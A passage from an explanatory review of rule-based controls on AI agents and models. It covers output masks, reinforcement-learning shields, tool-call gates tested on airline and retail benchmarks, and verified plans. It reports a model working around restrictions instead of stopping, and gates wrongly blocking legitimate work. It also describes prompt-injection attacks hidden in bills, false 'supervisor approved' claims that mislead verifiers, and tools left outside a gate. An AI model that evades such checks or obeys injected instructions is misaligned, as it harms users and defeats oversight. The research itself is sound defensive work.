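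### Whether masks harm reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether constraining a language model's output makes it reason worse. As Nguyen and colleagues recount, a 2024 study by Tam and colleagues found that models scored lower when they reasoned inside JSON than when they reasoned freely. Critics replied that such comparisons were unfair or that the prompts caused the drop.

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models, with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, on the same prompts and output formats with and without a mask. In one setup, the model wrote its reasoning and its answer as fields of a JSON object, and the mask applied to both. In another, the model reasoned freely and then gave only its answer in JSON, so the mask applied only to the answer. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K school mathematics problems that four of the models answered correctly.

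| Model | Reasoning in JSON, no mask | Reasoning in JSON, mask | Free reasoning, no mask | Free reasoning, answer masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 42.1 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 | 86.7 | 82.9 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.6 | 63.4 | 68.8 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.2 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 93.9 |

The mask raised every score in the table, but some of the gains are weak evidence of better reasoning. Without a mask, only 0.2% of Gemma's JSON outputs could be parsed. The scoring also rejected correct JSON inside a Markdown code block, which most real software could easily unwrap.

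Where the model reasoned mattered more on another task, joining the last letters of four names. With the mask on, Llama3-8B solved 2% of these problems when it reasoned inside JSON and 71% when it reasoned freely first. Asking for JSON seems to cause most of this loss, even without a mask. On a version with eight names, SmolLM3-3B wrote parsable JSON 98% of the time without a mask but got every answer wrong. It solved 14% after reasoning freely. The largest model did only slightly worse when reasoning in JSON (93% against 96% on four names), and Qwen3-8B did slightly better.

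Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, once the reasoning is fixed, masking can't make the correct answer less likely if the mask allows that answer. At each step, the mask divides the correct token's probability by *Z*, which is at most 1. The distortion described above is consistent with this result. In the five-bit example, the mask raises the probability of 00000 from 1/32 to 1/2 and leaves the other valid strings at 1/32.

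The proof doesn't cover a mask that restricts the reasoning itself, because the mask can remove lines of thought that lead to the right answer. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on competition problems by 6.6 points.

A mask can also enforce rules about the answer's content. In the study, this improved scores by as much as 17.4 points over enforcing the format alone. Llama3-8B made that gain when it reasoned freely about the four names and the mask then required exactly four letters. Enforcing JSON alone had added nothing. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but answered "oya". With the mask, it answered "oyaa".

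Letting the model reason freely and masking only the answer is therefore safer, and it added fewer than 15 tokens per output. The evidence comes from fairly small models with their built-in thinking mode turned off, and from JSON with one or two fields, so larger models and more complicated formats may behave differently.

### Shields in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. An agent that explores freely will sooner or later try harmful actions too. A shield is a mask that removes them. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to build one:

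1. A person writes a model of the environment, with its states, its actions and the probability of each outcome, and marks the unsafe states.
2. A program computes the risk of every action in every state.
3. The shield allows only the actions whose risk is at or below a chosen threshold. If there are none, it allows the least risky action.
4. The agent chooses among the allowed actions, both during training and afterwards.

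The risk of taking action *a* in state *s* is

```
risk(s, a) = sum over next states s' of  P(s' | s, a) × minrisk(s')
```

where `minrisk(s')` is the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from *s'*. The formula assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after this one action.

Suppose a grid has a dry top row, an icy middle row and a bottom row of lava. Moves on dry ground always work. On the ice, every move has a 0.1 chance of sliding the agent south into the lava instead.

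| Agent's position | Move | Risk | Threshold 0.15 | Threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry row | East, staying dry | 0 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Dry row | South, onto the ice | 0.1 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Icy row | North, off the ice | 0.1 | Allowed | Allowed as the least risky |
| Icy row | East, along the ice | 0.19 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Icy row | South, into the lava | 1 | Blocked | Blocked |

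Moving east along the ice has a 0.1 chance of ending in the lava at once. With probability 0.9, the agent reaches another icy cell, where even the safest move has a risk of 0.1. The total risk of moving east is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

Pranger and Könighofer trained agents on a similar grid with a slip probability of 0.1 and thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. An agent without a shield also learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training. In a second grid, where an opponent patrolled, the shield allowed no risk of capture. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and avoid the opponent, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid it.

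However, a threshold on each action doesn't limit the total risk. With the threshold at 0.15, the agent in the example may step onto the ice and back off again as often as it likes. Each trip has a 10% chance of ending in the lava, so the chance of ending there within ten trips is 65%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out this gap in the standard shields for probabilistic safety.

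They also prove that no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit between 0 and 1 and leave alone every agent that already stays within that limit. Suppose the limit is 50% and chance sends the agent into one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe door and a deadly one. An agent that would take the deadly door in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, but an agent that would take it in both always dies.

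On any single run, the shield observes the agent in only one room. If it blocks the deadly door there, it may interfere with an agent that would have acted safely in the other room. If it allows the deadly door in both rooms, the second agent dies. With a limit of zero, the shield can avoid this problem by blocking both deadly doors.

Heck and colleagues get around this by building a shield gradually from records of what the agent tries to do. The shield first allows only the safest actions. It then adds each recorded choice only if the worst agent the expanded shield would allow stays within the limit. In the example, it would allow the deadly door in whichever room came first in the records and block the one in the other room.

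### Plans masked by PDDL rules

A mask can also change with the situation. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (August 2026), Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues used PDDL rules to mask the plans of simulated household robots. A model that handles both images and text first explores the rooms through the robot's camera. A harness records what the model finds, such as an apple in the closed fridge, as the initial state of a planning problem.

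The model then writes the plan, and the mask allows only tokens that continue an action possible in the current state. For example, the model can't write an action that takes the apple out of the closed fridge. Once it has written the action that opens the fridge, the program updates the state and the mask allows taking the apple. A tree search like AlphaGo's uses standard planning heuristics to compare possible plans.

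The table compares these agents with the same Qwen3.5 models choosing each action directly from the camera image. Each score is the percentage of tasks completed in one of two simulators, VirtualHome (200 tasks) or ALFWorld (134 tasks).

| Model size | VirtualHome, mask and search | VirtualHome, direct | ALFWorld, mask and search | ALFWorld, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 94.5 | 5.5 | 90.3 | 1.5 |
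| 9 billion | 99.5 | 10.0 | 97.8 | 6.0 |
| 27 billion | 99.0 | 62.5 | 95.5 | 26.9 |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash, also choosing actions directly, completed 91.0% of the VirtualHome tasks and 50.8% of the ALFWorld tasks. The direct agents lacked both the PDDL rules and the harness that organized exploration, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

A separate comparison tested the mask and the search individually and together. All versions started from the state that the 27-billion-parameter model had recorded. On VirtualHome, the mask alone raised the score from 61.0% to 98.5%, and search alone raised it to 99.0%. On ALFWorld, the model scored 15.4% with neither, 32.3% with the mask alone, 29.2% with search alone and 95.5% with both. The mask ensures that the robot can carry out every step, but a plan made of possible steps may still not reach the goal, so the search has to find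 one that does.

When the model starts planning, it already has a complete PDDL problem, which an ordinary planner might well solve without a language model. The model's more distinctive contribution is probably finding the objects. Most of the remaining failures came from that stage. About 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks failed because the recorded state was incomplete or wrong, for instance because the model overlooked a fork that blended into the tabletop.

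### When the rules describe the world wrongly

A JSON grammar needs no facts about the world because it defines what counts as valid JSON. A shield or a PDDL mask depends on a model of the world, so its guarantee holds only if that model is correct. For example, the robot's plan was valid under a model of the room that left out the fork.

Shields need probabilities as well as facts, and people usually have to estimate the probabilities from data. Suppose an engineer tests the ice in the grid example with ten moves. There is a 35% chance that the agent never slips, and the most natural estimate of the slip probability would then be zero. With that estimate, the shield would let the agent walk along the edge of the lava.

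Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute a range for each probability and have the shield plan for the worst case within it. After ten moves without a slip, a 95% confidence interval for the slip probability runs from 0 to about 31%, so a shield with a 15% threshold would keep the agent off the ice. After 1,000 moves with 100 slips, the interval runs from about 8% to 12%, and the same shield would let the agent onto the ice.

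In experiments on three kinds of environment, including a version of Pac-Man, shields built from simple estimates often missed the required level of safety when there was little data. The worst-case shields met it, but agents using them earned less reward until more data narrowed the ranges. With very little data, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

A model of the world can also be too strict. If PDDL rules wrongly forbid an action, the robot never tries it, so the error is harder to notice than a wrongly allowed action, which fails when the robot tries it. To help find such errors, the harness can also record the network's probabilities before masking. If the network repeatedly gives a forbidden action a high probability, a person can check whether the network or the rule is wrong.

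## Rules that block an action after the neural network has chosen it

Unlike a mask, a gate tests an action only after the neural network has chosen it, as the airline gate did when it blocked a refund 30 hours after booking. For a language model that calls tools, the steps are:

1. The model writes a tool call, such as a request to cancel a booking.
2. The harness passes the call to the gate before running it.
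3. The gate looks up the recorded facts it needs, such as the fare class and the time of booking, and applies the policy's rules.
4. If every rule allows the call, the harness runs it. Otherwise, the harness sends the model an error message with the reason.
5. The model chooses what to do next. It may ask the customer a question, try a different call or give up.

The design is still neural-led, and the rules hold only a veto over the model's actions.

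In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) write their gates as short Python functions. Each one reads the tool's name, its arguments and the current database, and returns "allow" or "reject". The gates call no model and change no data, so the same call on the same database always gets the same result. If a gate crashes, the harness runs the call anyway. This keeps a crash from blocking a legitimate request, but it also lets through any forbidden call that crashes the gate.

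### Simplex: taking over instead of blocking

Control engineers have long used a stronger intervention. In the Simplex architecture, a capable but unverified controller runs a machine until a check fails, and then a simpler, verified controller takes over. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the architecture to about 20 years earlier.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its simple controller has one preset maneuver, which is to roll the aircraft and pull up. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the decision module that runs the check in a Simplex system can also return control once the danger has passed.

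The switch has to come early enough for the simple controller to succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from there on. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 meters per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 meters per second every second. It needs 40 meters to stop. At 30 meters from the wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 meters between checks, so the module has to switch once the wall is within 42 meters.

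*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rejecting or changing a single action from transferring control. A gate rejects the action and leaves the same model in control. This is usually enough for a refund, because the booking stays as it is while the model chooses another action. But an aircraft keeps moving, so a system that only rejected bad commands might still let it crash.

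Simplex takes over choosing the next step only after a check fails, whereas a process model sets the whole workflow. Customer service rarely has a simple controller that could finish the conversation, so the nearest equivalent is handing the customer to a person.

### τ²-bench and four kinds of check

Much of the evidence on gates comes from τ²-bench, the customer service simulation from which the airline examples are taken. It has 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks. The agent receives the company's policy as text, along with tools for reading and changing a database. At the end of each task, a program compares the database with the correct result. According to *PolicyGuard*, the customer in 24 of the airline tasks wants something the policy forbids, and the agent should refuse.

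The airline's tools don't enforce the policy. The cancellation tool, for example, cancels any existing booking, even if the policy doesn't allow it.

In 2026, four research groups used the benchmark to test different checks on tool calls. Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates by hand. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to extract the rules from the policy text. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a gate with a plan that a program verifies before the agent acts. *PolicyGuard* uses a second language model to veto tool calls. The table shows their scores on the 50 airline tasks.

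| Study | Agent model | What counts as success | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | One try | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | One try | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | One try | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | One try | 22.8% | 46.8% |
| He and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini | One try, no rule broken | 34% | 60% |
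| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | One try, no rule broken | 52% | 88% |
| *PolicyGuard* | GPT-5.4 | All four tries | 46% | 58% |
| *PolicyGuard* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All four tries | 72% | 78% |
| *PolicyGuard* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All four tries | 48% | 60% |

The studies differ in their models, settings and measures of success, so the table can't rank the checks. Within each row, though, the agent did better with the check than without it.

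### Why blocking an action can raise the success rate

A gate that can only block actions can help an agent finish more tasks, because some wrong actions can't be undone. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a booking that the policy doesn't allow them to cancel. Without a gate, if the model calls the cancellation tool, the tool cancels the booking and returns no error. None of the six tools that change the airline's database can restore the booking, so the task has failed whatever the agent does next. If a gate blocks the call, the booking is intact and the agent can still refuse the request.

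Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error. Most of the improvement from adding gates came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where the success rate rose from 14% to 33%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 47% to 52%, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of the tasks on all five tries with gates, compared with 8% without them.

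One customer in the benchmark gives the agent false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them succeeded in at most one of 16. The false information didn't affect the gate because it read the facts from the database.

A gate helps less when the tools already enforce the rules. The retail tools reject many forbidden calls themselves. On eight retail tasks, Reddy and colleagues' gates lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 57.8%. That drop may be due to chance, but a bug in one gate also blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

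The airline scores also reward inaction, since an agent that refused every request could pass up to 24 of the 50 tasks, or 48%. With Yu and colleagues' gate, Llama scored 46.8%, but it made only 28 changes to the database in 250 runs, compared with 413 without the gate. Gemma scored 47.6% with the gate, and its changes fell from 353 to 116. Much of the improvement in these weaker models therefore probably comes from stopping them from acting at all.

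*PolicyGuard* reports the two kinds of task separately, and the results fit this explanation. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only on tasks where the agent should refuse. On the 26 tasks that require a change, their scores stayed at 19% and 23%. Sonnet 4.6 improved slightly on both kinds.

### Turning a written policy into rules

Writing gates by hand takes time, and a company's policy changes. NOMOS uses a language model for this work, but only before the agent starts. People first prepare a list of conditions that a program can test, such as "the cabin is basic economy". The model then matches each sentence of the policy to a condition and to the tools it should restrict. It does this five times, and NOMOS keeps the rules that win a majority vote. At run time, the gate calls no model and takes a few microseconds per decision.

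The extracted rules are not safe to use as they are. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until authentication was complete, so no agent could have helped any customer.

A program can catch this defect, and rules that depend on an argument the tool doesn't have, by comparing each rule with the list of tools. It doesn't need to understand the policy. Yu and colleagues repaired or rejected 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail candidates for such defects. In a separate test without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked properly. A larger commercial model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

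Other rules run but misstate the policy. The telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The model wrote a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the agent should send them. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful conversations.

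Some mistakes survived both checks. The policy says basic economy flights can't be modified, but lets customers upgrade the cabin while keeping their flights. The same tool makes both kinds of change, and the extracted rule blocked both. The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used for comparison contained the same mistake.

They used those hand-written rules to count violations, so that the gate wasn't graded by its own rules. With the gate, the share of database changes that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. Retail success hardly changed, at 52.4% without the gate and 50.2% with it. However, 52 of the 239 successful retail runs without the gate had broken a rule, compared with 11 of the 229 with it.

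The 66.3% figure depends on how one reads the policy. The agent must get an explicit yes before it changes the database, but that could mean one yes per change or one for a whole list of changes. A programmer has to choose between these readings even if the company never did. Under the looser one, the airline figure without the gate is 36.8%.

The stricter reading also causes refusals that a customer would find hard to understand. In one run, the customer confirmed a booking, but the call failed because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, the gate blocked the call because the first attempt had already used the customer's confirmation. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again, but it apologized and transferred them to a person.

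### A verified plan behind the gate

When a gate blocks an agent's action, the agent may not find an alternative. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, which failed all five tries. SOTERIA gives the agent a plan to return to.

The model first writes the plan as a small program with branches. One example plan looks up a booking, computes its age, and cancels it if it is less than a day old. Dafny, an automated program verifier, checks every path through the plan against the formal policy. It rejects the example because the plan never checks whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. The model gets up to eight retries to repair a plan. The agent then works from the plan but may depart from it, so a gate still checks each call.

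Plan verification can also require a later action. In one set of tasks, the agent has to read a file back after writing it. A gate can't force the agent to do this, but the verifier can reject any plan that omits this step.

He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks: the airline and retail tasks and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long computer tasks. With SOTERIA, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.4% of the retail tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 46.5% when it had only the written policy. No model broke a formal rule in any run with SOTERIA. This is weak evidence of how well the rules capture the policy, because the gate blocks whatever the rules forbid. He and colleagues also corrected and added rules while auditing the results.

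When the system's components were added one at a time, the gate produced most of the improvement. On the airline tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 32% of the time whether or not its plan was verified. Building plans from ready-made, verified parts raised this to 38%, and adding the gate raised it to 62%. The gate didn't increase the share of tasks Gemini completed, which was already 62%, but many of the earlier completions had broken a rule.

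On Toolathlon, SOTERIA reduced the number of tasks Opus completed. Without any check, Opus completed 30.2% of tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With SOTERIA it completed 18.6%, all within the rules. SOTERIA also costs more to run because the model writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation. An airline task with Opus cost about $0.80, compared with $0.32 without SOTERIA. People also had to spend a few hours per benchmark checking and completing the formal rules.

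### A language model with the veto

Some rules depend on facts that may appear only in the conversation, such as whether the agent offered insurance and whether the customer answered. *PolicyGuard* therefore has a second language model read the whole conversation before each call that changes the database. This verifier works through a checklist for the tool, compares it with the original policy, and either allows the call or tells the agent what is missing.

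The verifier needed to see the conversation. When a simpler version ran without it, the agent failed in all 104 runs that required a change. *PolicyGuard* also did better than ToolGuard, which uses automatically written code checks that can't read the conversation. With ToolGuard, Sonnet 4.6's overall score fell from 72% to 58% because the code blocked too many legitimate changes.

But code can do as well as a model. Yu and colleagues built their own version of *PolicyGuard*'s verifier and compared it with their gate, which does read the customer's messages for confirmations. The two had almost the same success rate, 47.2% and 47.6%. But the verifier needed 347 model calls over 250 conversations, and the average conversation took 37 seconds instead of 21. With a local model as the verifier, the agent solved only 16% of the tasks on all five tries, compared with 32% with the gate.

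A verifier that reads the conversation can also be misled by false statements in it. *PolicyGuard* passed all 24 refusal tasks on every try with GPT-5.4, but only 21 when the customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request.

How well the verifier works also depends on the information it gets from the harness. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 airline and retail conversations with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, using GPT-4.1 mini as the verifier. Without any check, the agents made a forbidden change in 11.1% of conversations. The strictest check, which could block a call, didn't reduce that rate significantly.

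Im traced two failures to the summary that the verifier received, which kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail conversation, the order's status came at character 950, so the verifier couldn't confirm it and rejected a legitimate change five times, after which the harness ended the conversation. In the other, the summary had dropped the messages in which the customer proved their identity.

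Newer models are not necessarily better at this job. Im also had models judge 120 finished conversations. When given the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 forbidden changes but also rejected 40 of the 55 conversations that people had judged fully correct. Without the policy, it missed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes and rejected 11 of the 55 correct conversations.

### Wrong refusals and unreliable facts

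A rule written in code can be consistently wrong as well as consistently right. Reddy and colleagues compared each call their gates blocked with the correct solution to the task. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times, but the baggage gate was right twice and wrong 40 times. Developers therefore have to test each rule separately, because a good overall score can hide a bad rule.

Some policies can't become rules of this kind. The airline allows an insured customer to cancel for a reason that the insurance covers. A program can look up the insurance, but it can't easily establish whether the customer is really ill. Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that a program can decide from the database and the call, which excludes questions of legal interpretation and human judgment. Even people may disagree about such questions. Im's two annotators, reading the same policy, initially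 agreed in only 65% of the conversations on whether the agent had complied.

A gate also needs facts that don't come from the model it is checking. Otherwise, a mistaken or manipulated model could unlock the gate by wrongly reporting that the customer had said yes. NOMOS therefore accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's messages.

Yu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in documents the agent reads. One bill, for example, includes an instruction to send money to the attacker's account. The gate allows payments only to people the user has named or paid before. It reduced the success rate of attacks on a banking agent from 46.5% to zero.

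But in 8 of the 288 attacks, the agent sent a payment that the attacker had requested. The gate allowed it because the user had dealt with the recipient before, even though the user had never asked for that payment.

The same principle can block ordinary work. An agent in a company chat often has to send a message to a channel or open a link that it found while reading. A rule that allows only what the user has named blocks these actions just as it would block an attack. When there were no attacks, the chat agent completed 90.5% of its tasks without the gate and 14.3% with it.

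Facts from the user's messages can be wrong too. One user sent a message that contained a numbered list and a request to delete file 11. The gate blocked that deletion. The agent then deleted file 1, and the gate allowed it because a "1" appeared in the list.

### Actions that don't pass through the gate

These gates check only tool calls, so none could stop an agent from misinforming a customer, as Air Canada's chatbot did. *PolicyGuard* has the same limit, because its verifier runs only before a call that changes the database. Five attacks in AgentDojo's travel tasks succeeded despite NOMOS's gate. In four of them, the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend something in its reply, so the gate had no call to block.

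A rule can also miss a tool that has much the same effect as the one it restricts. NOMOS's banking rule about recipients covered sending and scheduling payments, but not editing a scheduled payment. An attacker could have redirected money by editing a payment if a broader rule hadn't covered that tool. In the retail tasks, the confirmation rule didn't cover the tool that changes a customer's address, and that tool accounted for 9 of the 40 remaining violations.

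An agent with a web browser or a command line may have many more routes to the same result, and it may try another if a rule blocks one. In some of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

A gate can block only the actions that pass through it. A rule about bookings is therefore usually safest in the booking system itself, because that system checks every cancellation, whichever tool the agent uses. Reddy and colleagues recommend building the policy into the tool where possible, as the retail tools already do for many of their rules.

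## A symbolic controller decides when the language model is called

In symbolic-led designs, such as the scripted refund dialogue, explicit code chooses each next step and calls the language model only for particular jobs, whereas a gate leaves that choice to the model.

### Process models for regulated work

Drug manufacturers already run much of their quality control through formal workflows. When a raw material arrives contaminated, staff must record the deviation, rate its severity, contain it, find the cause, propose a correction, get it approved and confirm that it worked. The investigator is not allowed to approve the correction. A program called a workflow engine tracks each case's stage and enables only the activities that belong to that stage.

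Companies have used such engines for decades, with people or simple scripts carrying out the activities. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, propose giving some of the activities to a language model. Rating the severity of a deviation would go like this:

1. The engine enables the activity "classify severity".
2. The harness writes a prompt with the description of the deviation, the relevant procedures and past severity ratings.
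3. The model answers minor, major or critical.
4. The harness checks that the answer is one of these three, and that a critical rating triggers the required notice to regulators.
5. If a check fails, the harness tells the model which rule it broke and asks again. Otherwise the engine moves the case forward.

The model can't skip an approval or close a case early, because the engine chooses the stage. But the model can rate a critical contamination as minor. That answer has the right format, so the engine correctly follows the workflow for a minor deviation, and regulators may never learn of the contamination.

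Rombach and colleagues accept that their guarantee covers the order of the steps but not the quality of the judgments, because no program can formally verify that a proposed correction addresses the root cause. They propose sending uncertain judgments to a person, which helps only if the model's uncertainty predicts its errors well. Their paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

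### Rulemapping and a German hate-speech law

Rulemapping, the legal system in which an expert draws a statute as a tree of questions, does have measured results. Von Cossel tested it on section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, which punishes incitement to hatred. A simplified version of the tree is:

```
punishable       = attack AND suited_to_disturb_peace AND protected_target
attack           = incites_hatred OR calls_for_violence
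protected_target = protected_group OR section_of_population OR individual_member
```

The model answers yes or no to each question on the right, using short notes that the expert compiled from legal commentaries and court decisions. Code then combines the answers.

One post in the dataset uses a derogatory nickname for ethnic Germans and calls for them to be wiped out. It meets two of the three conditions, because it calls for violence and Germans count as a protected group. It fails the third because German legal doctrine doesn't treat an attack on the majority population as suited to disturb the public peace, since the majority faces no realistic threat of exclusion. The correct result is therefore "not punishable".

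Von Cossel compared the tree with a single long prompt that contained the same definitions and described in words how the conditions combine. Two lay annotators labeled each post, and the table covers the 868 posts on which they agreed. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were punishable, and recall is the share of punishable posts that the system flagged.

| Model | Precision, tree | Recall, tree | Precision, long prompt | Recall, long prompt |
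|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Judging by the scores, roughly 80 of the 868 posts were punishable. With the long prompt, GPT-4o flagged about 230 posts and missed almost no punishable ones. With the tree, it flagged about 80 and missed about 13 punishable ones. The prompted models often treated offensive posts as illegal. Most of them flagged Holocaust denial, for instance, which a different subsection bans.

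The test probably makes the tree look somewhat better than it is. The dataset's creators computed their labels by combining answers to 15 smaller questions, much as the tree does, and von Cossel is affiliated with the company behind Rulemapping. On 102 posts that a legal expert had labeled, GPT-4o's precision was only 0.62 with the tree, though it was even lower with the long prompt, at 0.29. Only nine of those posts were punishable, so one error changes the scores considerably.

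The tree also made some models miss most of the punishable posts. GPT-5 mini found only 14% of them, because a single wrong "no" on a required condition clears a post and nothing later in the tree can correct it. Even a model that judges each of the three required conditions correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would find only 86% of the punishable posts.

Von Cossel suggests screening large numbers of posts with a simple prompt, then applying the tree to the flagged posts. This would save work, but the tree would still wrongly clear some punishable posts.

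### When a slow solver is worth its cost

Rulemapping calls the model for every post, but other controllers choose between two ways of solving the same problem. In SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI, a fast solver proposes an answer based on past experience, and a controller either accepts it or runs a slower solver that works through the problem. According to *Dual Process Motion Planning* (2026), the controller runs the slow solver only if the expected improvement justifies the extra resources.

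Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the slow solver is right 99% of the time but costs 0.1 to run. The controller should then run it if

```
0.99 − (accuracy of the fast solver) > 0.1
```

The controller should call the slow solver when the fast solver is right less than 89% of the time on problems of this kind. At 80%, the slow solver adds 0.19, which is more than the penalty for using it. At 95%, it adds only 0.04, so the controller should keep the fast answer.

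The rule depends on a good estimate of the fast solver's accuracy. If the controller assumes 95% and the true figure is 70%, it keeps answers it should have escalated. Each time, it gives up an improvement of 0.29 to avoid a cost of 0.1.

*Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to finding routes across a small grid with penalties for certain cells and moves. To keep the choice of solver quick, the controller makes its checks in two stages. It accepts the fast solver's move if the system has enough experience of that cell, the route is going about as well as usual, and the solver's confidence is high enough. Otherwise it checks whether there is time to run the slow solver and estimates how much reward that would add.

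At first the slow solver made most of the moves. The fast solver learned from those moves, and after about 450 of 1,000 routes it was making more moves than the slow solver. The combination earned more reward in less time than either solver alone.

In this experiment, though, the researchers set the required gain to zero, so any expected improvement justified using the slow solver if it could finish in time. The slow solver was also a model of human deliberation, not a symbolic reasoner with guarantees. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a later SOFAI system whose slow solver is a language model trained to reason at length.

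If a program can check the fast solver's answer, the controller doesn't have to estimate how accurate that answer is. *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (Khandelwal, Pallagani and colleagues, 2024) uses Mistral-7B, a small language model, as the fast solver. The controller checks every connection in the graph, sends the model a list of connected points that share a color, and lets it try again. If several rounds don't produce a valid coloring, the controller calls an exact symbolic solver.

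With 200 seconds per problem, the combination solved 76% of the 20-point graphs that have no valid coloring, while the symbolic solver alone solved 4%. But the controller accepted the model's answer "not solvable" without proof, and a model that always gave this answer would have scored 100% on these graphs. On 20-point graphs that have a valid coloring, where the controller checked the result, the combination solved 7% and the symbolic solver alone solved 5%.

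Most of the combination's large advantage therefore comes from unverified answers. Passing every "not solvable" answer to the symbolic solver would restore the guarantee, but that solver rarely finished in time on graphs of this size.

### The same solvers with and without a symbolic router

A controller can also choose a solver before it has an answer to judge. Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, compared a symbolic router with a language model that chooses the solver itself. Both systems ran Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. They had the same three symbolic solvers, for arithmetic, algebra and logic.

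The router replaces each part of a prompt with one of 12 labels, so "Calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. Each kind of problem has its own finite automaton, a small table of states and transitions, which reads the labels in order and accepts or rejects the prompt. If no automaton accepts the prompt, the router treats it as a word problem and sends it to the language model.

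A learning algorithm called L* built the automata by using either the language model or a simple rule to check whether particular sequences of labels belonged to a category. It then tested each automaton on 40 labeled prompts. After that, routing a prompt takes less than 0.05 milliseconds and needs no call to the model.

In the rival system, a tool-calling agent, the model reads every prompt and writes a call to one of the solvers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 new prompts, 25 of each kind. It also includes Program-of-Thought, an agent in which the model writes a Python program, and ReAct, an agent in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls.

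| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router, up to 512 tokens for word problems | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 98.3 |
| Router, up to 30 tokens for word problems | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 78.0 |
| Program-of-Thought | 96 | 88 | 16 | 88 | 72.0 |
| ReAct | 92 | 52 | 40 | 68 | 63.0 |
| Tool-calling agent | 95 | 76 | 59 | 5 | 58.7 |

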